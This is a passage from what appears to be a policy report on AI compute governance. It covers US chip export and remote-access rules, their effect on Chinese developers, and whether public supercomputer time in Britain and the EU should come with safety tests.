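The November rule may not survive a legal challenge in its present form. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority over all of it, because BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would expand its powers to cover remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

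BIS now also claims that some renting has been illegal since October 2023, when it banned exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China. BIS applies the ban when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. ABP Live, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia likewise won't sell to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms.

Congress may settle the matter through two bills. The AI Overwatch Act has its own provisions on remote access, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. Eastland reports that, as of early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include both in the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it.

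### Whether the controls slowed Chinese firms

The evidence is indirect. Chinese developers have far less compute than the leading American labs, but some of them, such as MiniMax and Z.ai, also have far less money. Nobody knows how many more chips those two would have bought in an open market.

American refusals to license exports were only one cause of the shortage. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped as of that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If each chip were about as fast as an H100, the approved chips would have had roughly half the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Nvidia has since stopped shipping its H200, the most advanced chip it could sell to China, though it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in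 the three months to October.

The growth of data centres in Southeast Asia suggests that the controls did more to move Chinese companies' computing abroad than to deprive them of it. Renting abroad probably delayed them and raised their costs, but the import figures don't measure by how much. Chinese companies also have domestic chips, and Meituan used Huawei's to train LongCat-2.0.

The lag between Chinese and American models is a poor measure of the controls' effect, because even a large loss of compute adds little to it. By the formula for the lag given earlier, cutting a follower's compute by a factor of c adds

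**extra lag in years = ln c ÷ ln G**

where G is the yearly growth in the leader's effective compute. If G is 30, halving a developer's compute adds only about two and a half months, which is less than the difference between the four-month and eight-month estimates of the lag. The controls could therefore have halved Chinese developers' compute without leaving a clear trace in those figures.

The published lags also date from when Chinese firms could rent chips abroad with little legal risk, so they are little help in predicting what will happen if the United States enforces the November rule. The first real evidence should come from models that Chinese firms train after February 2027.

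### Conditions on public computing time

When a start-up trains a model on a national supercomputer, the state owns the chips and also makes the rules for AI developers. It knows more about the project than a cloud company would, because applicants have to explain what they want to build. The staff who run the machine may also help get the training software working, as they do in Bristol.

Sovereign AI says companies that get time on Britain's AI Research Resource undergo due diligence and must be ready to comply with all applicable laws, including copyright law. The programme's published offer mentions no safety test that models must pass before release, although individual agreements could include one. Such a test would matter most for "dual-use systems", which have both civilian and military uses and are among the programme's focus areas. The government is also offering to pay companies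 to develop ways to manage the risks of AI agents.

EU law applies to the models that start-ups train on EuroHPC's machines, but it normally requires developers to test for serious risks only when training compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twenty times the amount used to train Tilde's model.

There is no clear example yet of a public programme that makes computing time conditional on safety-testing a model before release. But governments can attach demanding technical conditions. South Korea dropped Naver Cloud from its contest because the company had used parameters from a Chinese model, which broke a condition that protects the country's independence rather than safety.

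### Should public computing time come with safety tests?

A government can add a condition to an award without passing a law, because the start-up is free to decline it. Belfield makes a similar argument about chips in general: companies want them badly enough that governments can offer access in exchange for oversight. He suggests first requiring advance notice of large training runs, then adding risk assessments, stronger security and reports on how data centres are used, and finally requiring developers to get permission before releasing a model. He was thinking of the largest developers and wanted to leave low-risk runs alone, so applying all of these requirements to every start-up with an award would go further than he proposed.

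A basic test would be cheap compared with a full award, which is worth millions of dollars at commercial rates. By AISI's estimates, ten full-length attempts by a model to break into its simulated company network would cost less than $1,000, though the experts who design the test and interpret the results cost much more.

Companies like Cursor, which can pay for their own chips, would rent elsewhere rather than accept testing as a condition of using public machines. Most of the applicants in Britain are less likely to do so. The computing time in their average request would cost roughly $0.7 million to $1.7 million to rent, and few young companies would turn that down to avoid a few weeks of testing. The ones that did might be those with the most reason to expect a bad result, so tests on public machines couldn't replace rules that apply to everyone.

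Conditions could also slow research. A general safety review would waste the time of most research projects on Isambard-AI. A programme could test only models that a company plans to release and that can write software or design biological molecules. Even then, a vague rule could discourage useful security work in the way Cato describes. A company with a fixed delivery date would also need to know before training what the test involves and how long the tester may take.

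The hardest objection to answer is that a state promoting its own companies may not want to find fault with them. Sovereign AI invests in start-ups as well as giving them computing time, and its procurement scheme has up to £100 million to spend on their products. Officials who have publicly backed a national model would be embarrassed to delay its release.

Recent American chip policy offers an example of such a conflict. The Commerce Department licenses chip exports and investigates illegal ones. Its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department, according to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The Commerce Department said it followed proper procedure, and in November 2026 it put Megaspeed on its list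 of restricted companies. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also took the unusual step of announcing, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

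Britain could reduce the conflict by letting AISI run the tests and publish the results, and by giving the people who invest in start-ups no say in either. AISI would still be part of the government, but ministers would find it harder to ignore a bad result that was already public.

### Wider access and the number of developers to oversee

Governments give out computing time so that more companies and researchers can train models. If they succeed, they will also have more developers to oversee.

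The best case for wider access begins with how few companies now control advanced AI. Customers benefit when those companies have competitors, and a country with its own developers is less exposed to decisions like the one that took Fable 5 offline for 18 days. Researchers benefit too. The teams behind Apertus and Marin published their data, code and mistakes, which lets outsiders study how training shapes a model.

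Supporters can also argue that a typical award adds little danger. At 40% utilisation, the largest British award provides less than a quarter of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5's base model, which anyone can already download. A criminal would get a more capable model by downloading that one than from a start-up's first attempt to train one from scratch.

The best case for restricting access, or at least attaching conditions to it, is that even a single careless release may cause serious harm. Suppose every developer has a 1% chance each year of releasing something seriously dangerous, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so within a year is about 8% with eight developers and 63% with a hundred. The 1% is invented, and a start-up's chance is probably much lower than a leading lab's. More developers also mean more work for small teams like the EU's evaluation unit.

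Small training runs can also matter, because a developer can use a modest award to make a strong open-weight model better at one dangerous task. The comparison with Kimi K2.5 is misleading in that case, because the developer is adding to what the downloaded model can already do.

Which case is stronger depends on what the recipients train. A coding assistant built from scratch on a small budget adds little risk because better models are already available to everyone, so wider access is easy to defend. Biology is different, because one full British award would be enough to train a protein model like ESM3 at 40% utilisation, and two of the first six British recipients build biological models. Their models aren't necessarily dangerous, but a cloud company would see little difference between a protein model and a coding assistant, while a government that has read the application could test the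 protein model and leave the coding assistant alone.
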